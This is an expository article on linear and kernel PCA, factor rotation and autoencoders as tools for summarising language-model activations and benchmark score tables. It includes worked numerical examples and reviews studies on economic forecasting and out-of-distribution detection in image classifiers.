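# Nonlinear dimensionality reduction for summarising model activations and evaluation results

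## What does it mean to summarise thousands of measurements with a few factors?

Dimensionality reduction replaces many measured variables with a few derived ones while keeping as much of the original information as possible. Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933) developed the best-known method, principal component analysis (PCA). Factor analysis dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and proposed that a single unobserved ability lay behind all their marks. People who study language models face a similar problem, because they have many measurements that overlap heavily but cannot directly observe what makes them overlap.

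### Two tables

Those numbers come as tables with n rows, one for each observation, and p columns, one for each measured variable.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token at each layer. Recording one layer's activations over a body of text produces a table with a row for each token and a column for each activation dimension. The table has thousands of columns and can easily have millions of rows, since it is easy to run the model on more text. A single column usually has no obvious meaning.

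A table of evaluation results has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, which is a standard test such as a set of school-level mathematics problems. These tables are far smaller than tables of activations, because somebody has to build every model and run every test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 77 models and a handful of benchmarks. The table in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) has 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and the one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Public leaderboards occasionally allow larger tables, such as one in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) that covers 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. Unlike the columns in a table of activations, benchmarks have names and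 meanings, which makes it tempting to name the factors too.

### The linear factor model

The standard way to shrink either table is to assume that

X = F L' + e.

X is the n × p table after subtracting each column's mean. F is an n × r table of factors, which are unobserved variables that account for variation shared by many measured ones, and r is much smaller than n or p. L is a p × r table of loadings, the weights that link each factor to each measured variable. The dash means that L's rows and columns are swapped so that F can be multiplied by it. The last term, e, is the part of X that the factors don't account for. A model's score on a benchmark is then a weighted sum of the model's r factor values plus a remainder. With 100 models, 50 benchmarks and three factors, 450 numbers (300 factor values and 150 loadings) approximate 5,000 scores.

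Much of the theory comes from economics, where the rows are months and the columns are economic series. *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling* (Kutateladze, 2021) gives the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's national activity index, which is the leading principal component of many such series.

PCA estimates F and L in four steps.

1. Subtract each column's mean. If the columns have different units, also divide each by its standard deviation.
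2. Compute S = X'X/n, the p × p matrix of covariances between columns (correlations, if the columns are standardised).
3. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the directions v that S stretches without turning, so that Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along v.
4. Keep the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Up to a choice of scale they are the columns of L, and projecting the rows of X onto them gives F.

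Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive PCA by looking for the direction v of length one along which the variance, v'Sv, is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives Sv = λv, so v is an eigenvector of S. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, point out that the same directions also minimise the squared error of rebuilding the table from r numbers per row. The sum of the r retained eigenvalues divided by the sum of all p eigenvalues is the explained variance, the share of the data's total variance that the summary reproduces.

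*Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series* (Barigozzi, 2022) shows that the same factors can also be computed from the n × n matrix XX', whose entries compare observations instead of columns. For activations, the p × p matrix takes much less computation. Kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, starts from the n × n matrix but replaces its entries with a different measure of similarity.

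### Five benchmarks with correlations of 0.6

If every pair among five standardised benchmarks has a correlation of 0.6, the correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) makes each entry 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so equal weights form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.4. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0.4, as it is for any other set of weights that sums to zero. There are four independent directions of that kind, so the eigenvalues add up to 3.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 5, the number of benchmarks, as they must for a correlation matrix. The leading component therefore explains 3.4/5 = 68% of the variance, and each of the others explains 8%.

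The leading component is the average score. The other four are contrasts between benchmarks, and they all have the same eigenvalue, so the matrix gives no basis for preferring one contrast over another. The eigengap (the difference between neighbouring eigenvalues) is 3.0 after the leading component and zero after that. Software will still print four specific contrasts. In a real sample, noise will make their eigenvalues differ slightly and determine which contrast comes second, so an analyst who interprets that component is interpreting noise.

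The same matrix shows how PCA differs from factor analysis, which people often confuse with it. Factor analysis requires the leftovers in e to be uncorrelated across columns, so the factors have to account for all of the correlation, and each column keeps some variance of its own. Here, a single factor with a loading of √0.6 ≈ 0.77 on every benchmark accounts for all of the correlation, because the product of any two loadings is 0.6, the correlation between any two benchmarks. Shared variance then makes up 60% of the total, compared with the 68% that PCA gave. The extra eight points are benchmark-specific variance that the leading component includes because PCA makes no distinction between variance and covariance, as Tipping and Bishop explain.

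The discrepancy shrinks as the number of columns grows. For 100 benchmarks with the same correlations, the leading eigenvalue is 0.4 + 0.6 × 100 = 60.4, or 60.4% of the variance, while all the others stay at 0.4. This is the general pattern in Barigozzi's theory, in which the shared and specific parts of the data separate cleanly only as the number of variables grows without limit. The theory requires factors that affect a large share of the columns, and adding columns doesn't help separate a factor that affects only three. The choice between the two methods can matter a good deal for a table of eight benchmarks, but it probably matters little for the broadest factors in activations with thousands of dimensions.

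PCA and factor analysis also differ in how they handle units. Rescaling one column leaves a factor analysis essentially unchanged, but it can completely change the result of PCA on unstandardised data. A rating in the thousands, placed beside scores between 0 and 1, would dominate the leading component, which is why step 1 divides by the standard deviation. Rotating the original axes, however, affects factor analysis but not PCA. This favours PCA for activations, whose individual axes often mean little.

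### Rotating the factors

When r is two or more, the equation X = F L' + e does not have a unique solution. For any rotation matrix T, TT' is the identity, so (FT)(LT)' = F T T' L' = F L'. The factors FT and loadings LT differ from F and L but reconstruct the same table.

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose a coding benchmark depends only on one factor and a reading benchmark only on another, and some model has the values 1 and 2 on them. Turn both factors by 45 degrees:

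| | Original factors | After a 45° turn |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of the coding benchmark | 0.8 and 0 | 0.57 and −0.57 |
| Loadings of the reading benchmark | 0 and 0.8 | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| The model's factor values | 1 and 2 | 2.12 and 0.71 |
| Reconstructed coding score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reconstructed reading score | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The left-hand column describes a language model as having two separate skills, while the right-hand column describes it as having a general ability plus a tilt from coding towards reading. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so we can't use the fit to choose between them, however many scores we collect on these two benchmarks. The data can still determine the subspace, which is the set of all points that combinations of the factors can reach, here a plane.

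Choosing particular factors within the subspace requires an extra rule. Barigozzi counts r² restrictions, one for each entry of the r × r matrix that could transform the factors. PCA supplies these by convention, making the factors uncorrelated with equal variance and the columns of loadings perpendicular, and ordering the factors from most to least variance explained. Analysts who want readable factors often use a different rule, such as varimax, which looks for a rotation that makes each factor load heavily on a few variables and weakly on the rest. According to Jolliffe and Cadima, such a rotation preserves the total variance but spreads it more evenly, and the rotated factors can look quite different if the analyst keeps one more factor.

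*Actually, There is No Rotational Indeterminacy in the Approximate Factor Model* (2024) disputes the indeterminacy by proving that, as the number of variables grows, the normalised principal components converge to fixed limits, apart from their sign. PCA therefore estimates something definite, but this doesn't justify interpreting the factors as separate skills. PCA orders factors by variance, which depends on the columns someone chose for the table. With six coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks of the kind above, the coding factor comes first, and swapping those numbers reverses the order. The limit is unique for a given way of adding columns, but there is no natural way to add benchmarks to a collection.

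### Data on a curve

Everything so far assumes that the data lie near a flat subspace. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly around a circle of radius one. A single number, the angle, then describes each point. PCA finds a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so one component explains only 50% of the variance and it takes two to explain all of it. Keeping only the horizontal component also merges points that are far apart, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which both become 0.6. Because PCA's axes are straight, it needs extra components to describe curved data.

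A circle is a simple case of a manifold, a curve or curved surface of low dimension inside a space of higher dimension. Language models appear to contain such curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model counts characters and finds that the average activations for successive counts trace a helix-like curve. The paper's explanation is that neighbouring counts should have similar vectors and distant counts should not. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, but fitting the same pattern into a few dimensions forces the curve to ripple. A digest of the same title in the newsletter arxiviq reports that six dimensions capture 95% of the variance. If that second-hand figure is right, a linear method needs about six components to represent one quantity, the count.

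The bending may be slight over short distances. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that activations in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters vary in at most about 20 to 22 independent ways. It also measures very low local curvature, so a flat approximation should work well within a small neighbourhood. But even a gentle bend adds up over the whole data set, and a single global PCA has to cover all of it.

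It is hard to infer the shape of a data set from explained variance. When Jolliffe and Cadima ran PCA on nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, two components explained 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, and that total of just over 95% is compatible with two different interpretations. Jolliffe and Cadima describe a compact cluster, thought to be one species of early mammal, and a broader group from some related animal. *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) reanalyses the same teeth and concludes that they lie on a one-dimensional ring, and that the second component appears only because the ring is curved.

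### Reconstruction, sample size, stability, stationarity

Reconstruction quality is how closely F L' reproduces the original table. In the five-benchmark example, one component leaves 32% of the total variance unexplained. When this share is large, we may learn little about the original data from a finding about the factors. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of total variance as a common cut-off but call it subjective. In their example of air-pressure readings at 1,008 grid points, the leading component explains only 21% of the variance, yet it corresponds to the Arctic Oscillation, a major source of variation in weather. In activations, a direction with very little variance might still strongly influence what the model writes, but a method that minimises squared error will drop it early.

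Good reconstruction can also be an artefact of having too few rows. Any three points lie in a plane, so two components explain 100% of the variance in any table with three models, whatever the scores are. In general, n rows allow at most n − 1 components after the column means are subtracted. Whether a good fit is evidence of anything therefore depends on the sample size. Tipping and Bishop measured the effect on 38 virus samples with 18 variables each. A model that estimated all 171 variances and covariances freely had a prediction error of 3,193.5, against 14.8 for a model with two factors and 15.6 with three. Fewer factors helped because 38 observations were too few to support more. Adding columns doesn't fix this, because in Barigozzi's account more columns separate the shared part of the data from the specific part, but the estimates become accurate through having more rows.

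Stability is how closely a new fit, on another sample or from another random starting point, reproduces the same factors or the same subspace. PCA has no random start, so its results change only when the data do. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary, can also give different results depending on the random seed used to start training. If a factor disappears on refitting, its name describes only one run of the software. Because of the rotation problem, the stability of the subspace needs a separate check, since two fits may give the same plane even though every axis in it differs. The five benchmarks are a milder case, because each new sample would give nearly the same average score but four different contrasts.

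Data are weakly stationary if their mean, their variance and their covariances at any given lag do not change over time. Kutateladze assumes this throughout, and the same assumption lets Barigozzi apply ordinary PCA to time series. Score tables clearly violate this assumption. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) orders models by release date, and the scores rise from the early rows to the late ones, while old benchmarks drop out and new ones come in.

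A trend like that can produce a factor by itself. For example, scores on five otherwise unrelated benchmarks might all rise from year to year. If the rise accounts for 60% of each benchmark's variance and the rest is independent across benchmarks, every pair has a correlation of 0.6, and PCA returns the same eigenvalue of 3.4 and 68% of the variance as before. The factor then measures release date. Among models released in the same month, the correlations would be zero, and the average score would explain 20% of the variance, compared with 68% in the whole table.

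## How does kernel PCA work, and when does it beat linear PCA?

Kernel PCA transforms the data nonlinearly and then runs linear PCA on the result. Bernhard Schölkopf, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller introduced it in 1997. A well-chosen transformation lets a few straight axes describe curved structure, such as a circle. Transforming thousands of variables explicitly would often take far too much computation, but linear PCA can work from XX' alone, the matrix of inner products between observations. A kernel gives those inner products for the transformed observations without computing the transformation.

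### The derivation

Write φ(x) for the transformed version of an observation x. It has M entries, and M can be much larger than p. Put the n transformed observations into a table Φ with n rows and M columns, and subtract each column's mean. Linear PCA on this table looks for directions v such that

Φ'Φv/n = λv.

Φ'Φ is an M × M matrix, so solving this directly is hopeless when M runs to many millions. Kutateladze sets out the standard way round the problem. Dividing both sides by λ shows that

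v = Φ'a, with a = Φv/(nλ).

Every direction with some variance is therefore a weighted sum of the n transformed observations, and a holds the weights. However large M is, there are only n weights to find. Putting Φ'a in place of v and multiplying both sides by Φ gives

KKa = nλKa, with K = ΦΦ'.

Solving Ka = nλa is enough. Any other solution differs only by a vector that K maps to zero, and adding such a vector doesn't change the factor values Φv = ΦΦ'a = Ka.

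The entry of K in row i and column j is the inner product of φ(xᵢ) and φ(xⱼ). A kernel k(x, y) computes this inner product directly from the original observations. The calculation takes four steps.

1. Compute k for every pair of observations, which gives an n × n matrix of similarities.
2. Centre the matrix. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix.
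3. Find the eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue divided by n is the variance along that component.
4. Multiply each eigenvector (scaled to length one) by the square root of its eigenvalue. The result is a column of factor values, one for each observation.

Step 2 corresponds to subtracting column means in linear PCA. We never compute the transformed data, so we can't subtract its mean m directly. But (φ(x) − m)'(φ(y) − m) expands to φ(x)'φ(y) − φ(x)'m − m'φ(y) + m'm, and each of these terms is either a similarity or an average of similarities.

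With kernel PCA in this form, we find the factor values of a new observation by computing its similarity to all n original observations and combining these similarities with the weights in a. We therefore have to keep the original data after fitting, whereas linear PCA needs only the column means and r directions.

### Two rings

Suppose half of the observations lie evenly around a ring of radius 0.5 and the other half around a ring of radius 1 with the same centre. As with a single circle, linear PCA returns two components that each explain 50% of the variance. Neither component separates the rings, because on any straight axis the inner points fall in the middle of the range that the outer points cover.

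The kernel (x'y)² does better. For two variables,

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²,

which is the inner product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expression in y. The kernel therefore corresponds to a transformation from two variables to three. Kutateladze uses it for a classification example in which the true boundary between two classes is a circle. After the transformation, a flat plane separates them.

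Four points are enough to follow the calculation by hand. Take (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the outer ring, and (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) from the inner one. Their similarities are:

| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The row means are 0.3125 for the outer points and 0.0781 for the inner ones, and the overall mean is 0.1953. Centring turns the top left entry into 1 − 0.3125 − 0.3125 + 0.1953 = 0.5703. The centred matrix has just two eigenvalues above zero, 1.0625 and 0.28125, which make up 79% and 21% of the total. Step 4 then gives these factor values:

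| | First component (79%) | Second component (21%) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0.27 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.18 | −0.27 |

The larger component contrasts the horizontal axis with the vertical one. The smaller one gives the ring.

The complete rings behave the same way, except that the larger component splits into two equal ones. The three components then explain 39.5%, 39.5% and 20.9% of the variance. For a point at angle θ on a ring of radius ρ, the first two are ρ²cos(2θ)/√2 and ρ²sin(2θ)/√2, and the third is ρ²/√2 minus its mean. A plot of the first two components again shows two rings, with radii of 0.18 and 0.71. An analyst who keeps only those two retains 79% of the variance but still cannot separate the rings with a straight line. The third component separates them perfectly because it is −0.27 everywhere on the inner ring and 0.27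 everywhere on the outer one.

So the largest component need not be the useful one. This is also true of linear PCA, but it is easier to overlook here. We used the kernel to find the ring structure, and the usual rule of keeping the largest components discards it. The order of the components also depends on details unrelated to the rings. Without centring, the ring component would come first with 50%, because its mean is far from zero.

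This kernel also loses information because it can't distinguish a point from its opposite. For example, the coordinates of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) have the same squares and the same product, so the two points have the same factor values however many components are used.

### Choosing the kernel

Three families of kernel are common.

- The polynomial kernel is (x'y + c)^d. It corresponds to products of up to d of the original variables.
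- The Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the observations. Similarity is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width parameter γ determines how fast it falls.
- The sigmoid kernel is tanh(γx'y + c). It rises with the inner product but levels off at 1 and −1.

An activation vector with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, but the kernel (x'y)² needs only one inner product and one multiplication for each pair of tokens. The Gaussian kernel's transformation has infinitely many entries, one for every product of powers of the variables, as Kutateladze shows by expanding the kernel as an infinite series.

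A function of two observations is a valid kernel only if it never produces a similarity matrix with negative eigenvalues, since these would be negative variances. The sigmoid function doesn't always meet this condition. For example, suppose γ = 1, c = 1, and two observations of a single variable are x = 1 and y = 3. The squared distance between them after the transformation should be k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y), which comes to 0.964 + 1.000 − 1.999 = −0.035. No transformation into real coordinates can give a negative squared distance. Kernel PCA can still be run with this function by keeping only the components with positive eigenvalues, and it may work well in practice, but the derivation above no longer justifies it.

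The choice of γ matters at least as much as the choice of family. The rings show how:

| Method | Two largest components | Component that separates the rings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 50% and 50% | none |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.1 | 47% and 47% | third, 2% |
| Gaussian, γ = 1 | 30% and 30% | third, 10% |
| Gaussian, γ = 4 | 15% and 15% | third, 9% |
| (x'y)² | 39.5% and 39.5% | third, 21% |

At γ = 1 the ring component explains 9.8% of the variance and the next two explain 9.5% each. This eigengap is so small that noise in a modest sample could easily mix the three, spreading the ring over several components. The quadratic kernel avoids this problem because it has no fourth component. It suits the rings unusually well because the squared radius is the kind of quantity it adds, but we chose it already knowing that the data formed rings.

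These percentages describe the variance of the transformed data, so we can't use them to compare quality across rows. A kernel summary that explains 79% of the variance isn't necessarily better than a linear one that explains 50%, because the two figures refer to different variables.

### Linear PCA as a limiting case

Kutateladze proves that as γ approaches zero, the Gaussian and sigmoid kernels give the same factors as linear PCA, apart from scale and sign. The two components of 47% each at γ = 0.1 in the table are consistent with this.

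For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) is close to 1 − γ‖x − y‖² when γ is small. Writing out the squared distance gives

1 − γ‖x‖² − γ‖y‖² + 2γx'y.

Centring removes the 1 and the two terms that depend on only one of the observations, because each is constant along a row or a column. This leaves 2γx'y, so the similarity matrix becomes a multiple of XX', from which linear PCA gets its factors. Similarly, the sigmoid function is close to a straight line with slope 1 − tanh²(c) for small γ, and centring removes the constant.

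The two kernels are therefore fairly safe to try. If the data have no useful curvature, an analyst who tunes γ well should get results close to those of linear PCA and lose little. With thousands of variables, kernels also tend to act almost linearly at ordinary widths, so using one may change the results less than an analyst would expect from its formula.

At the other extreme, a very large γ makes every observation similar only to itself. The similarity matrix is then close to the identity matrix and all components have nearly equal variance, so a few components cannot summarise the data.

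### Getting back to the original variables

A linear summary is easy to convert back, because the product F L' approximates the original table. A kernel PCA summary can't be converted back this directly, because its reconstruction is a point in the transformed space, and there may be no point in the original space that maps to it. Researchers call this the pre-image problem.

In the rings example, if we keep only the third component, every point on the outer ring has the reconstruction (0.5, 0, 0.5). We can't convert this back to an input point, because no x satisfies x₁² = 0.5, x₂² = 0.5 and x₁x₂ = 0 together. We could search for the x whose transformed version comes closest, but that is a separate optimisation and the answer may not be unique. Here, x and −x always fit equally well.

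For the same reason, kernel PCA doesn't give loadings. The directions v are in the transformed space, and for a Gaussian kernel we can't even write them down in full. This is a serious drawback for evaluation results, because people usually want to know which benchmarks a factor depends on. An analyst can still correlate the factor values with each benchmark, but those correlations describe only the linear part of the relationship.

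However, we can measure the size of the reconstruction error without finding a pre-image. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it equals the length of the observation's projection onto the omitted components. Projections depend only on similarities, so the kernel is enough to compute them.

The formula Fang and colleagues give for this may be flawed. It multiplies the new observation's similarities by the discarded eigenvectors of K and takes the length of the result. If the eigenvectors have length one, this omits a division by the square root of each eigenvalue. Directions in which the original data hardly vary then count for very little, even though an unusual observation should stand out most in those directions. This may be why detectors based on the formula did worse in their test than detectors based on an explicit transformation,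 although the two should agree for a kernel whose transformation is known exactly.

### What to do with a million tokens

The n × n kernel matrix is small enough to handle easily for a table of 84 models, but it is the main obstacle for activations. A million tokens have 10¹² pairs, so at 8 bytes per number the matrix takes up 8 terabytes. The time needed to find all its eigenvectors grows with the cube of n. Linear PCA instead needs a covariance matrix, which takes up about 134 megabytes for 4,096 activation dimensions, however many tokens there are.

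Two common methods make the problem smaller by replacing the implicit transformation with an explicit one that has a manageable number of entries. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe and compare them in a longer follow-up with the same main title.

The Nyström method chooses m of the observations as landmarks and describes every observation by its similarities to these m points. It needs the n × m table of similarities to the landmarks, K₁, and the m × m table of similarities among the landmarks, K₂. The full similarity matrix is approximately K₁K₂⁻¹K₁' (with a generalised inverse if K₂ has no ordinary one). For a million tokens and 2,048 landmarks, K₁ takes up about 16 gigabytes and can be processed in batches.

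Random Fourier features draw m random directions ω from a normal distribution and m random shifts u between 0 and 2π, without using the data. For each observation x, the method computes √(2/m)cos(ω'x + u) for every pair of ω and u. If we multiply the cosines for two observations x and y and average over the random shifts, the result depends only on ω'(x − y). Averaging over the random directions then gives exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is the Gaussian kernel. With 4,096 features, each similarity is typically off by between 0.01 and 0.02.

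After either step, the rest is linear PCA on a table with m columns, and the only original data the analyst has to keep are the landmarks, if there are any. These steps add some instability, because random features depend on a seed, and so do landmarks when the analyst picks them at random. Exact kernel PCA, like linear PCA, has no random start.

### Forecasting the US economy

Kutateladze tested whether kernel factors predict better than linear ones, using 128 monthly series on the US economy from January 1960 to April 2020. He first made each series stationary by differencing it (replacing levels with changes), and he differenced price indexes twice. The eight targets were personal income, employment, housing starts, consumption, the money stock, the federal funds rate, consumer prices and the S&P 500 share index.

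For each target, he estimated factors from the other series and regressed the target on those factors and its own past values. He forecast 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead, using a rolling window of just under 120 months. Within each window, he chose the γ that best predicted the last five observations, so no forecast used later data. The forecasts cover about 50 years.

He divides each method's mean squared forecast error by that of the same regression with linear PCA factors, so a value below 1 means the method forecast more accurately than linear PCA. A sigmoid or Gaussian kernel was best in nearly 95% of the 56 comparisons, which covered eight targets at seven horizons each.

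That figure counts a win if either kernel beat linear PCA. Alone, the sigmoid kernel beat it in 51 of the 56 comparisons, and the Gaussian kernel did in 49. The comparisons aren't independent, because the horizons overlap and the series move together, so these counts somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence.

The gain depends strongly on the horizon. The sigmoid kernel's ratio averages 0.998 over the eight targets at one month, which is no real improvement, but 0.91 at twelve months and 0.90 at twenty-four. The best result at two years is 0.795, for the federal funds rate. Kutateladze notes that linear models are notoriously hard to beat over short horizons, and attributes the near-tie to the kernel methods' ability to approximate linear PCA when γ is small.

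The quadratic kernel (x'y + 1)² did worse than linear PCA in all 56 comparisons, with ratios from 1.07 to 4.00. Two older ways of adding squares also did badly. Running PCA on the variables together with their squares beat linear PCA only once, and adding squared factors to the regression produced a ratio of 386 for employment two years ahead.

Kutateladze suggests that the extra squared terms may make the estimates inefficient, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian kernel adds infinitely many terms and still does well. A more likely reason is that Gaussian and sigmoid similarities never exceed 1, whereas squares magnify extreme values. A month of financial crisis could then dominate the quadratic factors for as long as it stays in the window. The quadratic kernel in this test also had no width parameter, so it couldn't be tuned to behave more like linear PCA. Curvature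 in the data therefore doesn't justify using just any nonlinear method.

The test measures prediction, and a factor can help predict a target without reproducing the original 127 series any better. But the test is demanding because the factors had to be useful on months outside the sample that produced them, and researchers rarely test summaries of activations this way.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

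Kernel PCA is also used to monitor neural networks. An analyst fits it to activations from familiar data, then treats a new input with a large reconstruction error as out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source. The experiments below all use image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

Fang and colleagues took the 2,048 activations just before the final layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They fitted kernel PCA to these activations for the 1,281,167 training photographs in ImageNet-1K, which cover 1,000 categories. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar test images, then measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

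The comparison includes the cosine kernel, which is the inner product of two observations after dividing each by its own length. The false-positive rates, in per cent, were:

| Kernel | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear PCA) | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 |
| Gaussian | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Cosine | 67.3 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 8.3 | 58.4 |
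| Cosine, then Gaussian | 50.1 | 62.6 | 72.8 | 9.0 | 48.6 |

Linear PCA does worse than guessing on three of the four collections. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the activation vectors, which differ between familiar and unfamiliar images. If unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors, there is less to reconstruct, so they look more normal than familiar ones.

Dividing each row by its length removes that difference and accounts for 26 of the 36 percentage points between linear PCA and the best kernel. Using the cosine kernel is equivalent to rescaling the rows this way and then running linear PCA, so most of the improvement in this table comes from a simple preprocessing step. The Gaussian kernel's curvature adds the other ten points.

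On its own, the Gaussian kernel does no better than guessing, probably partly because γ was too large for vectors that had not been rescaled. A large enough γ makes every new image equally unlike all the old ones, which would reduce the classifier to guessing. A small enough γ should have reproduced linear PCA's 84.4%, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, but they take the result as a sign that the cosine step is indispensable.

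A fairer comparison also corrects linear PCA for vector length. An earlier linear method divides the reconstruction error by the vector's length and multiplies the result by another detection score. With a score computed from the classifier's outputs, this method had an average false-positive rate of 49.5%, against 32.7% for the cosine-Gaussian kernel. When Fang and colleagues combined both with ReAct, a stronger method that cuts off extreme activations, the rates were 18.7% and 17.7%, so the choice between linear and kernel PCA hardly matters once the rest of the detector is good.

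The kernel detector was also fast and needed little storage. With random features, kernel PCA took less than half a millisecond per input and less than 100 megabytes. Looking up the most similar training image instead took about 16 milliseconds per input and 20 gigabytes, with a false-positive rate of 54.0%.

In the 2025 follow-up, Fang and colleagues reduced the average rate from 48.6% to 38.2% by replacing the random features with 2,048 landmarks, using the training images about which the classifier was least confident. Landmarks picked uniformly at random gave 49.9%, about the same as random features, probably because both approximate the same kernel. The images about which the classifier was most confident gave the worst result, 58.2%.

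This is a good way to build a detector, but it is less relevant to summarising data. Those landmarks lie near the edge of the familiar data and help because they are unrepresentative. Typical landmarks are probably better for finding factors that describe typical activations.

Results also varied with the layer and the network. With random features, activations from the first of ResNet50's four blocks gave a rate of 80.9%, compared with 48.6% from the last. On a vision transformer, an image network whose architecture is closer to that of language models, landmarks gave 41.9%, random features 51.3%, and a much simpler score based on the classifier's outputs 41.0%. Averaging over the four collections hides some of this variation, but neither kernel detector was clearly ahead on its own.

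Both papers warn that γ needs careful tuning, and the follow-up finds the landmark version especially sensitive to its value. This is a problem for a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because whoever deploys it usually won't have examples of such inputs to tune on.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, avoided this problem by tuning on familiar data only. They ranked 22 detection scores on classifiers trained on four smaller image collections, and sorted the unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far by how closely they resembled the training images. For each setting, they identified the group of leading scores that did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

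On fine-tuned vision transformers, kernel PCA's reconstruction error was in the leading group at middle distance for three of the four training datasets, and it led alone for one of them, CIFAR-100. It was not among the named leaders at near or far distance, or for VGG-13, an older type of network trained from scratch.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to how tightly the activations of each class cluster. In their VGG-13 networks, each class's activations have nearly collapsed to a single point, and scores based on distances to classes or boundaries work well. The transformers show much less collapse, which leaves more structure within each class for a reconstruction method to capture. Activations that language models produce in the middle of a text have no obvious classes to collapse to, so the transformer result may apply better to them, though this is a guess.

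They also tried a linear alternative, fitting a separate PCA to each class and using the one for the class that the network predicted. This improved the linear reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on the VGG-13 networks and in 26 of 32 on the transformers. On the transformers, it also raised the number of leading groups that included linear PCA from one to three. Several flat subspaces can approximate a curved or clustered data set quite closely, and unlike kernel PCA, they keep loadings and an easy way back to the original variables.

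## How do learned factor models compress activations?

Learned factor models fit their transformation to the data, whereas in kernel PCA the analyst chooses it in advance. Training usually adjusts the weights of a small neural network until it reconstructs the activations accurately. The models differ mainly in the constraints they place on each token's summary.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave 420 prompts, each combining a time with a day of the week, to the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token. PCA showed the days arranged in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's prediction of the day changed smoothly, so the model seems to use this arrangement.

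In an idealised version, the days lie on a circle of radius one around the origin, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), and times of day fill the gaps between days. Linear PCA needs two components of equal variance to describe this or any other evenly covered circle.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The encoder, the part up to the middle layer, turns p numbers into r numbers, which are the factors. The decoder, the rest of the network, turns the factors back into p numbers. Training reduces the squared difference between input and output.

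An autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear is almost PCA. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) explains that the trained decoder covers the same subspace as the r leading principal components, but its factors can be correlated and come in no particular order. Dropping one factor therefore doesn't leave the best summary with r − 1 factors, and a smaller summary needs a new training run. On the circle, a linear autoencoder might use the directions of Monday and Tuesday as its axes, which span the plane but are far from perpendicular.

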